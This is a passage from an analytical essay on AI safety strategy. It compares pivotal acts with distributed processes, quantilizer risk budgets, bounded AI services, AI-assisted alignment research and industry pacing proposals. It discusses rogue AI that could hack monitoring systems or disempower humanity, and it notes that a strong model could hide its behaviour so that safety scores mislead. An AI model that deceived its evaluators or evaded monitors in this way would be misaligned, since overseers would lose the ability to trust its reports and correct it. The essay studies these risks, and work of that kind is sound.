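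The second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, imagines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that can shut down any computer that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, but Critch would call it a *pivotal process* if many states and companies each built a part. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak system could perform a pivotal act, but takes this as a reason not to ask any single institution or AI to do the whole job.

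A process made up of many parts would require much less optimization from a quantilizer than a single decisive task. If a government is already fairly likely to pay for better network security, an AI that helps it choose a good programme needs only a few bits of selection. The other parts of the process would still have to happen, and Critch doesn't predict that they will.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking what "way more secure" meant, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had used burning all GPUs as his example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought vagueness could make Critch's plan sound less frightening than it was. Other commenters added that a program able to recognize rogue AI would be complicated and need constant updates, so a rogue AI could probably hack it. A false alarm might also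 mean an attack on another country's territory.

These objections seriously weaken the example, but not the broader idea that safety can come from many sources. One commenter argued that people rarely make complex systems safe through heroic interventions. Firefighters might save a nuclear plant, but most of the plant's safety comes from layers of ordinary precautions. Bensinger objected that people who rely on a general rule like this get no warning of an exception, and that advanced AI could easily be one.

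Bensinger also pointed out that "safe" can mean either causing no harm or preventing it. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful developer that declines to act may cause no catastrophe but fail to prevent one. Adding participants could slow the most careful developers when they have the least time.

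Bensinger suggested a pivotal act that would destroy less property. An AI would build fast emulations of human brains, and thousands of copies of the best thinkers would monitor the world's AI projects. This act might not suit a quantilizer any better. Bensinger later used brain emulation as an example of a goal for which a random successful plan would very probably kill everyone.

Soares shares the worry that a pivotal act gives a few people control over the future, but he would prefer that they end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to some better process. He doubts that a committee could end the immediate danger. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he expects people to destroy themselves by accident within a few years of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) if no pivotal act takes place.

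### Whether small improvements can add up

Gradual improvements can replace a pivotal act only if they reduce the danger quickly. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% in the first year that one is possible. The table shows the total risk if the annual chance then changes at different rates.

| Yearly risk after the first year | Total over ten years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 89% | 100% |
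| Falls by a tenth each year | 75% | 88% |
| Halves each year | 35% | 35% |

In the third row the danger practically ends, although no single year or action is decisive. In the second row the world improves every year but probably still doesn't survive. A pivotal act that ended the danger at once but had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe would be better than the first two rows and worse than the third. If its risk were 5%, it would be better than all three. Yudkowsky thought that developers who could build an AI that wasn't roughly certain to kill everybody could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort.

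Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) gives reasons to hope that an aligned AI could reduce the risk from unaligned AI in several ways, none of which would have to be pivotal. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy", perhaps including badly protected computers, that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

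Christiano also thinks pivotal acts are politically unrealistic. A company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could impose any other policy too, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Ordinary political influence would have to be unusually successful to achieve the same restrictions, but Christiano still gives it a better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

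Christiano still agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could well disempower humanity, that there may be only a few years between weak and very strong systems, and that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment. They disagree mainly about how much useful work AI will do before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) described a world that runs on many separate AI services. He thought people were wrong to picture advanced AI as one agent with plans of its own. AI development already consists of separate tasks, such as collecting data, designing a network and testing the result, and separate systems could automate them one at a time. Systems could automate engineering or medicine in the same way. Each system would provide a service with a limited task, a limited budget and a deadline.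 Together the systems would be general because they could keep producing new services.

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from an observation that supports this. AIs had solved several grand challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people expected them to need. The pattern has since weakened, because the same general-purpose models, such as Claude, now do advanced mathematics, write software and answer everyday questions.

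Drexler's services are modest because their tasks are narrow, while a quantilizer can take on a broad task but is modest in how strongly it optimizes. Developers may optimize the services very strongly. Drexler even argued that this can make a service safer, because a system that has to do one job with as few resources as possible has little room for unrelated abilities.

A quantilizer could provide services too, but its risk budget would have to cover all of them. If N tasks have separate hidden costs, each with a catastrophe probability of c under the base distribution, the total risk is at most N × c/q. To keep this within a tolerance of e, the operators need

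q ≥ N × c/e.

Suppose c is one in a trillion and the tolerance is one in a thousand. For a single task, q can be as low as one in a billion, or about 30 bits. For a million tasks, q can be no lower than one in a thousand, or about 10 bits. For a billion tasks, q must be 1, which allows only imitation. A plan that relies on many small benefits therefore needs each task to be extremely safe. Translating a letter is probably safe enough, but advising a government may not be.

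The usual objection to Drexler is that safe services don't stop anyone else from building a dangerous agent, perhaps out of the services themselves. Drexler answered that a world with very capable security services could withstand such an agent if it had prepared in time. The dispute is then about whether the services will protect enough of the world before the first dangerous agent appears, and nothing about the services guarantees that they will.

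Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, expect change to take longer than that. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity, which transformed industry over decades because factories had to reorganize before they gained much from it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and adoption, and expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They want governments to make society more resilient to failures and attacks, and doubt the wisdom of relying entirely on controlling one powerful system.

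The mathematical results of 2026 show how fast AI methods can improve, but they don't refute claims about how fast people adopt AI. But slow adoption limits benefits more reliably than it limits harm. A hospital has to retrain its staff before a new system helps its patients, whereas an attacker can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without the staff changing anything.

### AI that speeds up safety research

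Alignment research is the modest use of AI that comes closest to what a pivotal act was supposed to achieve, because it could make later, stronger systems safe. Christiano expected AI to help in small ways first, by suggesting ideas, finding problems in them and proposing changes. By the time AI could double the speed of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

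Yudkowsky doubts that AI can do this safely. In a late 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, he compared asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". He suspected that optimists keep their proposals abstract and picture different tasks at different moments, such as designing nanotechnology when asked how powerful the AI is and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. The budget condition for quantilizers prevents this mistake because the success probability p and the catastrophe probability c have to describe the same task.

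Shah accepted that most safety measures fail for a sufficiently intelligent AI. But many raise the level of intelligence at which disaster occurs, and Shah thought there was a real chance they would raise it far enough for AI to do the necessary work first.

People can do useful alignment research but can't perform a pivotal act, so a commenter on Ngo and Yudkowsky's dialogue inferred that some range of AI ability should allow superhuman alignment research but not a pivotal act. The range might be so narrow that AI would pass through it almost at once. The commenter also thought that safety measures such as quantilization often reduce an AI's ability, so an AI that would be dangerous without them might be too weak to perform a pivotal act once they are applied.

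The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because even when people can do a kind of research, a safe machine might not be able to do it much faster. The easiest way to fill that gap is to imagine many fast copies of a researcher no cleverer than a person.

Another commenter suggested that even a narrow theorem prover might be worth its risk. Researchers tend to avoid ideas that depend on a statement they expect to be hard to prove, and a strong prover would let them explore those ideas with little effort. The same commenter proposed rating safety strategies by how much risk each extra bit of optimization adds. Taylor's bound gives such a rate for quantilizers, since each extra bit doubles the limit on expected harm.

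The plan to use AI to solve alignment is not entirely circular, because a system just capable enough to take over the research may be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one. Critics argue that developers who knew how to build a powerful optimizer without bad goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* adds that companies relying on this plan are admitting they can't solve the problem themselves, and are trusting a technique that nobody in history has used.

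Developers would also have to hold AI at that level for a while. A contributor to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thinks the main difficulty is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that there will probably be no such separate stage, because AI will improve continuously and unevenly, and companies will have deployed agents widely in high-stakes settings by the time an expert AI scientist exists.

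How much alignment research gets done in the available time depends on what else the AI speeds up. Suppose that at today's pace, AI would take two years to go from useful to catastrophically dangerous. If AI makes all AI research three times as fast, the two years shrink to eight months, but researchers still get two years' worth of alignment work done. If alignment research becomes only one and a half times as fast while other AI research still triples in speed, they get one year's worth.

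The comparison also depends on what companies choose to do. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* suggests that pausing at roughly human-level AI for even a few years to work on safety would improve the situation massively, but describes such a pause as unlikely.

### What automated researchers have done

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested the idea at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

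This strongly supports Christiano's prediction that AI would help with alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. But researchers could already measure each of these failures, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try again. There is no score for a failure that nobody has thought of, and a strong model could make a score misleading by hiding its behaviour.

Judging research without such a score is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. If each pair counts once, random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, and choosing the best of several models makes a high score by luck more likely. Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated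 the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found two of them near chance and one below it.

The results can be expressed in bits by comparing each judge with random choice, which picks the expert-preferred proposal half the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time makes that pick 1.2 times as likely, which is about 0.26 bits of useful selection per pair. A judge who is right 77% of the time provides about 0.62 bits, and a perfect judge provides 1 bit. So an AI that writes a thousand proposals an hour isn't much help if the best available judge can barely tell which are better.

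Christiano wrote that checking is much easier than generating in virtually every field of research. The first study fits this claim, since an experiment does the checking there, but the second makes the claim doubtful for untested proposals. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. A developer who can't judge a proposal might still trust it because of how the AI works, much as people trust an expert with a good record. For a quantilizer, this trust would come from the base distribution.

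### What the help amounts to so far

Outside safety research, the measured benefits of AI are real but far from transformative. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day.

If these scientists work 40 hours a week and spend all the saved time on more of the same work, they get about 21% more done. The field's chance of proving the theorem would rise from 1% to about 1.2% each year, and from 26% to about 31% over thirty years. That gain is worth having, but it reduces the selection needed by only about a quarter of a bit.

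The real gain may be smaller, because not all the saved time turns into results. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when the early stages of research get easier, testing and checking become the bottleneck. A mild optimizer that only suggests ideas would face the same bottleneck.

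The effect on the economy is also small so far. The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of that comes from spending on AI rather than from its use. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption, though a few years of data can't show whether adoption is about to speed up.

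Some modest work could matter more for safety than for GDP. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years.

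This is a small part of the secure internet Critch imagined, and it partly answers Yudkowsky's question about what "way more secure" means. For one library, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. But Yudkowsky asked about software that would stay secure even against Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory cells. A proof about code usually assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it wouldn't rule out such an attack.

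All of this evidence concerns modest uses of AI. It is weak evidence about mild optimizers, because the systems involved were produced by strong optimization through reinforcement learning, which puts no fixed cap on the density ratio. A system that saves a scientist seven hours a week might still be one that no safe q would have produced.

A quantilizer based on ordinary human work might bring similar benefits in formal verification, because people already write formal proofs and a computer can check each step. Running a long research project would be harder, because nobody can check most of its decisions right away.

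### Agreement in place of a pivotal act

A pivotal act was meant to stop careless developers, and an agreement might do the same with less force. Yudkowsky didn't expect an agreement to work. He argued in 2022 that if powerful developers all hold back, they only delay the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely everywhere.

The idea has gained support since then. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more specific measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and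 let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait before each one stretches the interval to about nine months, so four models would take three years instead of two. By Yudkowsky's standard, this only delays the danger, because development doesn't halt. But it gives safety researchers 50% more time, which could matter a great deal if they are making progress and very little otherwise.

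The wait would also give operators time to measure c when selection is mild. With q = 0.01 and a tolerance of one in a thousand, they would need about 300,000 samples, all harmless. Sixty-seven reviewers, each reading 50 plans a day, could check that many in 90 days. At q = 2⁻⁴⁰, the same schedule would take about 750 billion reviewers. A delay of a few months therefore makes a safe quantilizer more practical, but forty bits of selection would remain impractical.

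David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some merit, because mandatory assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But rules that favour large companies could still reduce the risk.

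A voluntary slowdown also faces a legal obstacle. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September and several other industry leaders backed the call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). A law would avoid this problem, since companies that obey the same law haven't made a private agreement. But a US law would not bind developers in other countries, and the letter's signatories asked for an international effort.

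These events weaken Yudkowsky's claim that the necessary measures are politically unthinkable, but no government has yet agreed to anything close to what a pivotal act was supposed to do.

### A developer who limits q

Without an agreement, a company that accepts a limit on q has to compete with companies that don't. Suppose two companies each offer an AI to the hospital from the earlier example. One uses q = 0.1 and brings a real benefit. The other uses q = 0.01, which cuts the recorded waits further but does more harm than good.

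A hospital that compares AI systems by recorded waiting times will buy the one that optimizes past the safe limit, and this will harm its patients. If the hospital could see the hidden harm, it would buy the system that stays within the limit. Systems that stay within the limit therefore lose sales when customers judge by the same score that the AI optimizes, and gain sales when customers find out about the harm in time.

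Narayanan and Kapoor give an encouraging example from self-driving cars. Waymo tested its cars cautiously and outlasted the less careful Cruise, which lost its California permit for driverless cars after an accident. But a car crash is visible, and regulators can link it to a company within days. Customers may never notice a rare flaw in an AI research assistant, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no market in which the company responsible could lose business.

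Even if the careful company stays in business, its limit protects the world only from its own system. Suppose six developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| What changes | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% |
| One developer reduces its own risk to 0.1% | 23% |
| The other five each reduce their risk to 4% | 23% |
| Both | 19% |

The second row illustrates Yudkowsky's objection with numbers, since making one developer almost perfectly safe hardly changes the total. The third row shows how a modest system could still matter. If its work on security or alignment helps every other developer become slightly safer, it does about as much good as its own developer's restraint. The other developers would have to adopt the results, which is more likely if doing so takes few resources and doesn't weaken their products.

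A developer that loosens its limit from 0.1% to 5% raises the total by only about four percentage points and may gain a large share of the market. All six developers have this incentive, so a limit on q would probably need a common rule.

Such a rule would be hard to write. Most AI systems are trained models with no q to report. A company that does use a quantilizer could keep retraining its model on the selected outputs and truthfully report a mild q each round, however far the model had moved from the original. The rule would therefore have to fix the base distribution as well as q, and inspectors would need access to the company's training records to check that the base distribution hadn't changed.
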